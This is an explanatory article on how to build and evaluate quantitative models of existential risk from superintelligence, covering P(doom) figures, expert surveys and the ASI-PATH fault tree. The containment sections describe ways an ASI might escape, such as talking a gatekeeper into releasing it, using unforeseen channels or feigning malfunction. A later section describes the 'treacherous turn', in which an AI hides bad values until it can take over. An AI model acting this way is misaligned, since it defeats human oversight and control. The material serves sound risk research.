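# Quantitative models of existential risk from artificial superintelligence, and how to evaluate them

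## What it means to put a number on superintelligence risk

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is artificial intelligence significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. No known system meets that description. In a small literature, researchers consider how likely ASI, once built, would be to destroy or permanently disempower humanity, and some give probabilities.

Quantitative models of superintelligence risk estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides such catastrophes into extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but have lost any real influence over civilisation's direction and any realistic way of regaining it.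 A disaster that killed billions but left the survivors able to rebuild would not count.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) explains that in safety engineering, a risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A model of cyberattacks might therefore estimate the chance of losing more than a given number of dollars in a year. For existential catastrophe, the analyst has fixed the severity in advance at the top of any scale, so only the probability over a stated period is left to estimate.

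### The basic scenario

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, lay out the classic story in five steps:

1. Humans create a seed AI, a system able to improve its own hardware or software.
2. The seed AI undergoes recursive self-improvement: it builds a more capable AI, which builds a more capable one again. This run of successors is the takeoff.
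3. The takeoff produces one or more ASIs.
4. An ASI gains a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination.
5. The ASI uses that advantage to cause a major global catastrophe, such as human extinction.

The last step doesn't require the ASI to hate anyone. Barrett and Baum cite Steve Omohundro's argument that almost any simple goal could be unsafe, since even an AI built to play chess well might hoard the world's resources to play better. They also cite writers who expect sufficiently intelligent minds to become cooperative on their own. People dispute the earlier steps too, including whether humans could ever build a seed AI that takes off.

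The five-step scenario also covers only one route to catastrophe, a single rogue system. Sienicki and Sienicki list harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment as separate routes to the same endpoints, and the scenario describes none of them well. Its probability should therefore be lower than the probability of AI catastrophe of any kind.

### Two meanings of probability

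The US aviation regulator requires that failures which would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) converts this to one such event in 114,155 aircraft years. Probability here means long-run frequency, the share of trials in which the event happens as the number of trials grows. Airlines fly enough hours for people to do much of the counting needed to estimate it.

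A 10% probability of an ASI catastrophe is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly someone expects the event given what they know. It can't be a frequency taken from past cases, because no such catastrophe has happened, and the loss is permanent by definition, so nobody will ever have a series of them to look back on. Bets are the usual way to make a degree of belief precise. Someone with a 10% degree of belief regards £10 as a fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if the event occurs. This definition fits human extinction a little awkwardly, because nobody could collect on the bet.

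People can hold different degrees of belief, but the rules of probability still apply. A person cannot coherently think that a takeoff followed by a catastrophe is more likely than a takeoff. They also have to revise their beliefs when they see new evidence, and Bayesian updating determines by how much. Suppose someone puts the probability of catastrophe at 10%, then sees an experimental result that is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Their odds of catastrophe should rise from 1:9 to 2:9, or a probability of about 18%. Touzet and colleagues recommend Bayesian updating for AI because the events are rare and knowledge keeps changing, and they consider long-run frequencies often inapplicable in such conditions.

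The arithmetic of updating doesn't supply the starting probability. Two people can update correctly on the same result and still disagree because one began at 1% and the other at 50%. A forecaster's calibration, meaning how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, gives some reason to prefer one starting point to another. But calibration can only be measured on questions that have already resolved, so a forecaster's record has to come from questions about something other than existential risk from superintelligence.

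### One event given another

A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the assumption that another has occurred. Analysts write it P(B | A), "the probability of B given A", and the chance of both events is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A).

An imaginary ASI project has two safeguards, restrictions built into the system itself and a second AI whose job is to stop the first. Each safeguard fails with probability 10%. Let A be the failure of the first safeguard and B the failure of the second. If the failures are independent, P(B | A) equals P(B), and both safeguards fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. But if one team designed both safeguards with the same blind spots, the second might fail half the time when the first does. The probability that both fail would then be 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. Each safeguard would still fail 10% of the time overall, so testing them separately would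 not reveal the difference.

If a single failure were enough for disaster, the same dependence would lower the risk. The chance that at least one safeguard fails would drop from 19% to 15%, because the failures tend to happen together. An analyst who wrongly assumes independence can therefore overestimate or underestimate the risk, depending on whether disaster requires one safeguard to fail or all of them.

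Touzet and colleagues give a more everyday example, phishing attempts against a company. A model that treats each attempt as independent and equally likely to succeed underestimates the chance that one eventually gets through, because real attackers learn from their failures and improve.

### From a guess to a model

The quickest way to put a number on the risk is to ask someone for an overall guess. The guess can reflect routes to catastrophe that nobody has written down, but readers can't see the reasoning behind it.

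Two analysts can both put the five-step scenario at 4.5% while disagreeing about two of the steps. In this invented example, both give a probability of 0.5 that a seed AI would take off, 0.9 that the takeoff would reach superintelligence, and 0.5 that an ASI would gain a decisive advantage. The first analyst thinks a seed AI is very likely, at 0.8, but gives only a 0.25 probability that an ASI in a dominant position would cause a catastrophe. The second gives 0.25 for the seed AI and 0.8 for the catastrophe. Multiplying the five probabilities gives 0.045 in both cases.

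Then somebody builds a seed AI, and the first analyst's probability rises to about 6% and the second's to 18%. They had disagreed all along, but their overall figures didn't show it. Breaking the question into parts would have shown the disagreement beforehand and identified the event to watch for.

A chain like this only works if each probability is conditional on the steps before it and has its own support. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that evidence that one step is plausible does not automatically support the whole pathway. For example, an alarming result about an AI system's abilities might be evidence about the takeoff step but not about the world domination step.

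Most stories branch, so analysts usually need more than a chain. Four tools recur:

- A fault tree works down from an unwanted event to the combinations of causes that could produce it. An AND gate joins causes that must all be present, and an OR gate joins causes of which any one is enough.
- A Bayesian network is a graph without loops in which arrows run to each event from the events that its probability depends on. The analyst supplies the conditional probabilities, and can then work out how an observation at one point should change the probabilities elsewhere.
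- An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with decisions added. Some of its nodes stand for things that somebody chooses, such as whether to fund safety research, and the arrows from them show which probabilities the choice would change.
- A Monte Carlo simulation runs a model thousands of times, drawing the inputs at random from distributions that express the analyst's doubt about them. The outcome is a spread of results, which shows how much of the range the doubt leaves open.

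### Why anyone would do this

Barrett and Baum diagrammed the scenario in a model called ASI-PATH but assigned no probabilities, because they thought that estimating them rigorously would take much more research. They still expected the diagram to be useful. It shows what could happen and where the main uncertainties lie, and readers can use it to find early events worth monitoring and points where an intervention might interrupt the path.

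Probabilities let an analyst compare options, such as whether a review board for risky projects would lower the total risk more than the same money spent on safety research. Murray and colleagues add that numbers make mistakes visible. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in annual damage and the damage stays flat, its builders know to review the model, whereas a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong. This benefit applies mostly to recurring harms. For a one-off catastrophe, the annual figures stay at zero until it is too late to review anything, so the case for numbers rests more heavily on comparing options and finding where people disagree.

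The standing objection to quantifying superintelligence risk is false precision. Touzet and colleagues, who favour quantification, warn that people give too much weight to numbers, especially precise-looking ones, and that a quantitative estimate is only as good as its assumptions. Barrett and Baum responded to this kind of worry by arguing that uncertainty about the inputs is a reason to quantify carefully rather than avoid it. That seems right, but it leaves open whether anyone can quantify this risk carefully enough for the answer to matter.

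### The steps of the work

In rough order, someone who builds and judges such a model has to:

1. Fix the outcome: what counts as the catastrophe, by what date, and under what conditions.
2. Draw the pathways that lead to it, and decide how the events on them combine.
3. Supply the inputs, the probabilities and quantities that the model needs before it gives a result, from evidence where there is any and from experts where there isn't.
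4. Carry input uncertainty, the doubt about those values, through to the result.
5. Look for what is missing. Model uncertainty is doubt about the structure itself: a wrong gate, an overlooked dependency, a scenario nobody drew.
6. Test the model, or some part of it, against evidence that played no role in building it.
7. Use the result in a decision.

In practice, modellers repeat these steps, because they may find a gap late and have to redraw the model. Testing is the hardest step because the event being modelled has never occurred.

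### Where things stand in 2026

There is no agreed best method. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers of the most advanced models to meet the "state of the art" in several parts of their risk management. According to The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), neither the code nor the AI Act behind it specifies what makes a practice state of the art, or how to decide between competing claims. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports no consensus on which kind of diagram suits which kind of AI risk. Other fields, especially nuclear power and aviation, have many established techniques, but according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), people have so far made only limited use of them for the most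 capable AI systems.

Most existing quantitative work is about people misusing AI to mount cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Murray and colleagues started with cyberattacks because AI is already raising the risk there and the harm can be measured in dollars. Even there, they found little data linking actual damage to AI. For biological weapons, the lack of attacks in recent years at least sets an upper limit on the estimates.

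The risk of loss of control is even harder to estimate. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines it as advanced AI systems coming to operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it, and reports that experts disagree about how likely it is. Jackson and colleagues note that it has no historical analogues from which to map the possible scenarios. The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes evidence on AI risks in general as slow to emerge and difficult to assess. The five-step scenario is about as far from the available evidence as any AI risk.

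Murray and colleagues intend their procedure to cover loss of control as well as misuse. It first estimates a baseline, the harm attackers would do with little or no AI, and then how much AI adds. This suits cybercrime, where past attacks provide data for the baseline. But an ASI takeover can't happen without AI, so its baseline is zero and the whole estimate would have to come from the second step, which relies on expert judgement.

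## Fixing the outcome, the conditions and the time horizon

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with humanity's, at one in ten over the next hundred years. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Hubinger's similar figure is for a narrower outcome and a tenth of the time. An estimate like these has a definite meaning only if its author specifies what counts as the catastrophe, what conditions are assumed, and by when it would have to happen.

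### What counts as the catastrophe

Sienicki and Sienicki define three endpoints (extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment) strictly enough for an analyst to assign probabilities to them, though they give none themselves. A disaster that wrecked every government would not cause extinction unless some further mechanism reached people who live far apart and depend little on infrastructure. Even centuries of ruin would not count as irreversible collapse if recovery stayed possible. Permanent disempowerment could happen without any disaster if people gradually handed decisions to AI systems and could no longer take them back.

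Anyone alive in 2100 will know that extinction hasn't happened. They may not be able to tell whether a collapse or a loss of influence is permanent, because failing to recover by a given date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible.

The endpoints also overlap. Suppose an analyst assigns probabilities of 2% to extinction, 1% to irreversible collapse and 7% to permanent disempowerment. Extinction ends human influence, so the 7% may already include the 2%, and adding the three figures would then count extinction twice. Depending on the overlap, the probability of at least one endpoint is between 7% and 10%.

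A forecaster's probability of "AI doom" can differ by a factor of twenty depending on whether the term means any existential catastrophe or only human extinction. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, a list of published figures, includes Peter Wildeford's probabilities for different scenarios this century. His scenarios for an existential catastrophe involving AI add up to about 25%. That total includes 13 percentage points for a rogue AI that becomes the world's only real power, 4 for a group of humans who use AI to take over the world, and 7 for a future in which AI broadly shares human values but people abuse animals or digital minds on a terrible scale. Only 1.2 points are for complete human extinction. Wildeford later revised his total to 22%.

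Paul Christiano, a former head of research at the US AI Safety Institute, gave separate estimates for two outcomes in 2023. He put the probability that humanity will have irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50%, and the probability of extinction as a result of building it at about 20%. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that, in September 2026, Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. This can't be read as an update to either earlier figure, because it gives no number and concerns a different outcome and time horizon.

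Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, cite an argument that irrecoverable collapse is possible but extremely unlikely. If that is right, most of the difference between estimates of extinction and estimates of existential catastrophe comes from disempowerment. People are most likely to misunderstand each other about this outcome, because they first have to agree on which kinds of influence matter.

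### What the figure assumes

Ord has a second figure on the AI Impacts list. If someone creates something more intelligent than humans this century, he gives a 20% chance that humanity fails to survive in charge of its future. His 10% has no such condition. If both figures refer to the same catastrophe, and it can't happen without such an AI, they are related by

P(catastrophe) = P(smarter-than-human AI) × P(catastrophe | smarter-than-human AI)

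0.10 = 0.5 × 0.20,

which implies a 50% chance that somebody builds the AI this century. A reader who compared Ord's 20% with someone else's unconditional 10% might conclude that Ord was twice as worried, when the two people could agree on everything.

Many authors leave the condition out. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50%. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that he gave no time horizon in the statement it cites. He has since made the estimate conditional on ASI being created. Someone who shared his view of ASI but thought there was only a 20% chance of anyone building it this century would put the risk for the century at 10%.

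Other conditions concern what people do about the danger. In 2020, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, put the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 5%. In 2021, he put the probability of extinction at 33% to 70% if nobody tried to address the danger. The higher estimate doesn't necessarily mean he changed his mind, because it excludes the work he expected other people to do.

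Andrew Critch, another safety researcher, gave an 80% chance in 2023 that humanity would not survive the next 50 years, and over 90% without a major international effort to regulate AI. These two figures don't determine how much he thinks regulation would lower the risk, because the 80% already allows for the possibility that governments act. If we treat the second figure as exactly 90% and Critch thought a major effort had an even chance of happening, his estimate of the risk with one would have to be 70%, since the average of 70% and 90% is 80%. If he thought an effort had only a 20% chance, that estimate would have to be 40%. Even a full set of conditional probabilities might not show how much regulation itself would help, because a world in which governments manage to cooperate on AI probably differs from other worlds in other helpful ways.

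### Changing the horizon

The simplest way to convert a probability from one period to another is to assume that the risk is constant. If the probability of catastrophe in each period is p, given survival up to that point, the probability over n periods is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the risk is a constant 10% per century, the chance of surviving ten centuries is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the risk over the thousand years is about 65%. The equivalent annual risk is 1 − 0.9^(1/100), or about 0.105%. Dividing 10% by a hundred gives 0.1%, which is close enough here, but this method becomes inaccurate for larger risks.

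The same formula puts Ord's and Hubinger's estimates on a common scale. A constant risk of 10% per decade is about 1.05% a year, ten times the annual rate implied by 10% per century, and it compounds to 65% over a hundred years. The Los Angeles Times article gives Hubinger's horizon as "the next decade", but the summary above it has "this decade", a small slip that would shorten the period for the same risk to roughly four years.

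A constant rate is a reasonable starting point for asteroid impacts. It is doubtful for ASI, because most of the stories about how ASI causes a catastrophe put the danger around the time that people first create it. Before then the risk from ASI is zero. Afterwards, people may have learned how to control such systems, or a well-behaved ASI may protect them from the others. An analyst who expects a peak needs a separate risk for each year, h₁, h₂ and so on, each conditional on survival so far, and the total is

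1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ).

Two analysts can agree on the risk from ASI this century but disagree widely about the risk over all time. Suppose that somebody will certainly create ASI eventually, with a 50% chance of this happening this century, and that ASI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe on arrival and none later. The risk is then 10% this century, the same as Ord's figure, and 20% over all time. If the risk were instead a constant 10% per century, the risk over all time would approach 100%.

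Ord predicts that humanity's dangerous period will last at most a few centuries, because people will either learn restraint or destroy themselves, so he doesn't expect the risk to stay constant. Wildeford is less sure that the danger will end soon. He gives a 65% chance that humanity reaches 2100 without AI having ended the "time of perils", either because nobody has built very capable AI or because such AI has not made the world safe. An estimate of the risk by 2100 counts all of these outcomes as survival.

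A 10% probability may also express doubt about a single fact rather than a recurring risk. Someone might think there is a 10% chance that controlling an ASI is impossible, which would make disaster certain, and a 90% chance that it is easy. If ASI arrives this century, their estimate of the risk is 10% both for this century and for all time, so compounding it over later centuries would be a mistake.

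### Lists of P(doom)

P(doom) is an informal term for the probability a person assigns to an AI catastrophe. Published lists put many people's figures in a single column, and often give the outcome and time horizon only in a footnote or not at all. The figures below are all around 10%.

| Whose figure | Outcome | Condition | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | None stated | By 2120 |
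| Hubinger, 2026 (over 10%) | Human extinction from AI | None stated | Next decade |
| Shah, 2019 | Things with AI do not go well | No additional safety work by people focused on the long term | None stated |
| Adam Gleave, 2019 (10–20%) | AI causes a significant risk of harm | Best-case safety efforts | None stated |
| Christiano, 2019 | Expected loss of the future's value through failure to align AI | None stated | None stated |

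Christiano's 2019 figure is an expected loss, not the probability of an event. An expected loss of 10% could mean a 10% chance of losing everything or a certainty of losing a tenth.

It can also be unclear whose judgement a figure represents. In 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, gave over 50% as his own impression of the risk and 10% to 20% after taking other people's opinions into account. Both are sensible answers to slightly different questions, but the first kind is better for averaging across experts, because the second already includes some averaging.

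Better definitions wouldn't resolve all of the disagreement. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has given an estimate of less than 0.01%, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy one of at least 99.9%. No plausible choice of outcome or time horizon reconciles those figures. According to the AI Impacts list, many contributors also described their figures as quick guesses or said that they varied from day to day, so small differences between two people's figures mean very little.

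### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, avoids some of these problems by putting the same questions to many researchers. It ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 answers of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Different groups of respondents saw different versions of the extinction question. In the main version, they estimated the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One variant added a limit of 100 years, and another specified human inability to control advanced AI as the cause.

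AI Impacts conducted the fourth edition in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives its main results.

| Edition and wording | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, main version | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2023, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| 2023, through inability to control AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| 2024, main version | 10% | 18.3% |

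In the 2023 answers, the median probability of extinction through inability to control AI was 10%, twice the 5% median for extinction through AI advances in general. Inability to control AI is only one way for AI advances to cause extinction, so its probability should not be the higher of the two. No individual respondent contradicted themselves, because different people answered each version. Perhaps naming a cause made extinction easier to imagine. A modeller who used both medians as inputs would have an inconsistent model.

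The time limit changed the answers surprisingly little. If respondents had assumed a constant risk over an unlimited future, their answers to the main version, which had no time limit, should have been close to 100%. They must have either expected the danger to pass or read the main question as being about the next few decades.

The wording of a question also affects the dates respondents give. In the 2024 edition of the survey, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2098. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. The gap matters for any estimate with a fixed end date, such as Joseph Carlsmith's, which stopped at 2070. If 2042 is about right, most of the dangerous period might fall before 2070, but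 if 2098 is, most of it falls after.

The medians also hide wide disagreement. Headlines in early 2024 said that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts. But answers to the main version of the question ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), and the mean was three times the median because a minority gave very high figures. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the version, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. In the December 2024 edition, the middle half of the answers fell between 1% and 25%, according to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

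The respondents may also be unrepresentative of AI researchers. For the 2024 edition, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, received 2,052 replies (a 10% response rate) and analysed 1,580 of them. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample. About 51% of the 1,489 people who answered an extinction question gave a probability of at least 10%, which is some 760 people, or 4% of those invited. The researchers who didn't reply probably don't all put the risk below 10%, but their views are unknown.

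More strongly self-selected audiences give very different answers. Before a public event at Harvard on existential risk from AI, the organisers asked the audience a slightly altered version of the 2023 question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the researchers. Self-selection probably explains much of the difference, although the organisers also added the word "unimpeded" to the question, used ranges instead of free-form answers, and asked more than two years later. In a February 2026 survey of attendees at a summit on existential security, the median was 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

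The AI Impacts surveys are best read as showing that a large share of the AI researchers who reply consider the risk far from negligible. The surveys are not precise enough to choose between 5% and 10% as a model input, because changing the wording of the question can by itself move the median from one to the other.

### Reading a published figure

A reader who meets a new figure can work through these questions:

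1. Is it the probability of an event, or an expected loss?
2. Does the outcome include only extinction, or also collapse and disempowerment? Would survivors who might recover count?
3. Which causes count? Ord's 10% is for unaligned AI and leaves out people who deliberately misuse AI that does what they want.
4. Does the figure assume that somebody builds ASI? If so, how likely does its author think that is, and by when?
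5. Does it assume that governments and safety researchers do nothing, carry on as now, or do their best?
6. What is the end date, and from what year does a phrase like "the next decade" run?
7. Has anyone converted it from another period, and did they assume a constant risk?
8. Is it one person's own impression, one person's view after listening to others, or the median or mean of a group? How did the group come to be asked, and how many of them declined?
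9. When did the author give it, and have they changed it since?

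## Drawing the pathways as a fault tree

Barrett and Baum drew ASI-PATH as a fault tree, which works down from the catastrophe to its possible causes. According to Jackson and colleagues, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale use of the method to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system.

Two formulas do most of the arithmetic. If several events are independent and have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the probabilities at the gates are

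AND: p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If two independent failures each have a probability of 30%, an AND gate gives a combined probability of 9% and an OR gate gives 51%. Choosing the wrong gate can therefore cause a larger error than estimating the probabilities poorly.

### Six conditions

The top event in ASI-PATH is a major global catastrophe caused by an ASI. It happens if an ASI gains a decisive strategic advantage and then acts unsafely. Each half depends on three conditions, and AND gates join them all, so the catastrophe requires all six:

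1. **Takeoff is possible.**
2. **Humans create a seed AI.**
3. **Containment fails.** Containment is any measure that keeps an AI from ending up as an ASI with a decisive strategic advantage.
4. **Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.**
5. **The AI does not make its own goals safe.**
6. **Nothing deters the ASI.** Even an ASI with unsafe goals might hold back if somebody convinced it that acting on them was against its interests. Bostrom argues that an ASI with a decisive advantage would be undeterrable.

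Since Barrett and Baum left the probabilities to later research, the numbers below are invented. They assume that the six conditions are independent.

| Condition | Invented probability |
|---|---|
| Takeoff is possible | 0.8 |
| Humans create a seed AI | 0.5 |
| Containment fails | 0.6 |
| Human attempts at safe goals fail | 0.5 |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.9 |
| Nothing deters the ASI | 0.95 |

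The product is 0.103, so the top event has a probability of about 10%. Halving any one of the six would halve the total.

Whoever supplies the numbers for the tree has to make two of the choices in the previous section. The tree has no end date, so "humans create a seed AI" could mean by 2050 or ever, and its definition of catastrophe is loose. Barrett and Baum assume, without endorsing the view, that humanity losing control of its own destiny is not in itself catastrophic. An analyst who counts permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe may disagree. If an ASI's dominance is already the catastrophe, the last three conditions drop out, and the probability in the invented example rises from 10% to 24%.

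### Routes to a seed AI

Barrett and Baum model two main kinds of seed AI. One is an AI of novel design, which doesn't copy the whole human brain. It might be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), with roughly human ability or better in all respects, which could design better AIs because people can. It might also be a specialist that is worse than people at most things but very good at programming and AI research. Another possibility is neuromorphic AI, which copies part of the brain. It might have human patterns of thought without human motivations, which could make safe goals harder to achieve.

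The other kind is whole brain emulation, a copy of a human brain running as software. This requires scanning a brain in enough detail, turning the scan into a digital model of its neurons, and running the model. All three steps have to succeed, so this branch has an AND gate, whereas any one kind of seed AI would be enough.

The tree also has nodes for "other" designs. These keep it formally complete, but they are the hardest to quantify because it's unclear what evidence could bear on a design nobody has described.

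ASI-PATH leaves out a fairly obvious route, in which people build an ASI directly, without self-improvement, so any probability calculated from it excludes that route. A companion chapter, *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development* (Barrett and Baum, 2017), includes it in a simpler tree.

### Containment failure

Containment has two lines of defence. Takeoff limits stop an AI from improving itself into an ASI. Superintelligence containment stops an existing ASI from gaining a decisive advantage.

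Takeoff limits can fail in a hard takeoff, which is too fast for people to intervene, or in a soft one, which is slow enough that they can. In either case, the AI might improve by getting more hardware, faster hardware or better software, which makes six kinds of takeoff. A single AI's takeoff can't be both hard and soft, so the probability of one or the other is the sum of their probabilities. The OR formula above is for independent events and would give too low a figure.

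Containment of a superintelligence can fail because the developers never try it. They might not know how, might think it pointless, or might want their ASI to dominate. Containment can also fail because the ASI escapes. Bostrom suggests that it might, for example, talk a gatekeeper into letting it out, use a channel to the outside world nobody had thought of, or pretend to malfunction so that people switch off the restrictions.

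Barrett and Baum's wording is inconsistent about how the two lines of defence combine. They first describe an OR gate, writing that containment fails if takeoff limits fail *or* if superintelligence containment fails. Their next sentence begins "In other words" but describes an AND gate, in which an ASI gains a decisive advantage if the seed AI takes off *and* the resulting ASI is not contained.

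Given the paper's definition of containment, the gate must be an AND, because an ASI gains a decisive advantage only if both lines of defence fail. A model built from the first sentence would use an OR gate, which treats a takeoff as a complete failure of containment even if the ASI stays confined. Suppose takeoff limits fail with probability 0.8 and superintelligence containment with probability 0.75. The AND gate gives 0.6, the value in the invented example. The OR gate gives 0.95, which would raise the probability of the top event from 10% to 16%.

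The AND gate combines these branches into 84 routes to a decisive advantage, because there are seven ways to get a seed AI, six kinds of takeoff and two ways for superintelligence containment to fail. Engineers call a combination of events a minimal cut set if removing any one event from it would prevent the outcome. Listing the routes is useful even without probabilities, because we can then count how many a proposed safeguard would block. For example, a safeguard that works only in soft takeoffs would block half of them.

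### Failure to make goals safe

Barrett and Baum call their modelling of goal safety exploratory, because nobody agreed on what it takes to make an ASI's goals safe. They break the problem down in two ways.

One version of the tree groups attempts to make the AI safe by type. Some researchers wanted developers to prove mathematically, before launch, that the AI's safety measures were correct, for instance that its goals would stay the same as it improved itself. Others, including Goertzel and Pitt, preferred to steer the AI's goals during takeoff with reward and punishment, a bit like raising a child. This requires a takeoff soft enough to leave time for it. It also allows an earlier launch, which may matter to developers racing each other. Supporters of proofs replied that developers who skipped them might wrongly believe that an AI's goals would remain safe outside its training environment.

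Any attempt can fail because nobody really makes it, the theory behind it is wrong, somebody implements it badly, or an adversary interferes, or for some other reason. Each of these failures can happen before or during takeoff. With three types of attempt, including a catch-all, that makes 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 bottom nodes. It would be a mistake to estimate these as independent events, because one philosophical error about which goals are safe could ruin both a proof and a training programme.

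The other version goes by safety measure. Developers could build four kinds into the seed AI before takeoff:

- measures that lead to safe goals in the eventual ASI
- measures that keep the AI's goals stable as it improves itself
- openness to correction by human trainers during takeoff
- anything else that might help.

They could also take measures during takeoff. Barrett and Baum assume that nothing would work afterwards, because an ASI would presumably be impervious to human intervention.

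They didn't know how these measures combine, so they drew two gates labelled "AND/OR?". One joins the four built-in measures, and the other joins the built-in measures to those taken during takeoff. Both gates join failures, so an AND gate means that the goals are unsafe only if all the measures fail, and any one working measure is enough for safety. An OR gate means that a single failure makes the goals unsafe, so every measure has to work.

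The invented example shows how much this matters if we replace the 0.5 for failed human attempts with four built-in measures. We assume that each measure fails independently with probability 0.3, and we ignore anything people might do during takeoff. The other five conditions multiply to 0.205. If all four measures must fail, the probability that human attempts fail is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, and the probability of the top event is 0.17%. If one failure is enough, these probabilities are 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, and 15.6%. The second total is about 94 times the first, although each measure is equally likely to fail in both cases.

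Barrett and Baum suggest assigning a probability to each possible gate. An analyst who gave each an even chance would get a total risk of 7.9%, nearly all of it from the OR gate. That figure would describe neither case well, since the analyst believes the risk is either tiny or about 16%.

Their remarks suggest a third possibility. They note that safe goals may be useless if the goals aren't stable, which suggests that those two measures are needed together. They also note that an AI open to correction may need neither, because its trainers could adjust its goals later. If both remarks are right, human attempts fail when openness to correction fails and at least one of the other two measures fails. Leaving out the "anything else" measure, the probability is 0.3 × (1 − 0.7²), or about 15%.

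| How the measures combine | Human attempts fail | Top event |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the four is enough | 0.8% | 0.17% |
| Openness is enough, or safe and stable goals together | 15% | 3.1% |
| All four are needed | 76% | 15.6% |

Working out which measures depend on which others would be better than assigning odds to AND and OR gates. Safety researchers can study these dependencies without agreeing on how likely an ASI is.

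### Five interventions

ASI-PATH is partly an influence diagram, because it has decision nodes for five things people could do about the risk.

| Intervention | What it influences | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Boards that review risky research | Each route to a seed AI, and whether developers use containment | Boards may misjudge projects, and could miss secret or foreign ones |
| Encouraging safety research | All 30 ways for goal safety to fail | Funders have to know which research lowers the risk |
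| Enhancing human abilities | The three kinds of soft takeoff | It may come too late, and enhanced people might build an unsafe ASI |
| Confinement, meaning restrictions built into the AI | Escape from containment | It may not hold against an ASI |
| Enforcement, in which AIs stop other AIs | Escape from containment | The enforcers must be both able and motivated to do it |

Barrett and Baum draw a separate arrow to each bottom node because an intervention can have different effects on different routes. For example, a review board might stop a large neuromorphic project but have little control over an AI that emerged from the internet.

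The arrows in the paper are only illustrations, and at least one more seems necessary. Enforcement is supposed to make escape less likely, but Barrett and Baum include "another AI, as in AI enforcement" among the adversaries that could make an AI's goals unsafe. Enforcement could therefore also make unsafe goals more likely, and an analyst who followed only the arrow to containment would overrate enforcement.

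### The Bostrom–Goertzel model

Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) gave the first numbers for ASI-PATH in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*. They matched each of three disagreements between Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel to a condition in the tree.

**Containment.** Bostrom warns of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI with bad values might behave well until it is strong enough to take over, because it realises people would reprogram it or shut it down if they knew. Goertzel thinks an AI less intelligent than people would struggle to keep up such a complicated deception, and would probably show its bad values before it learned to hide them. Baum and colleagues call this the "sordid stumble". It would make containment easier, because people would notice the problem while the AI was still weak.

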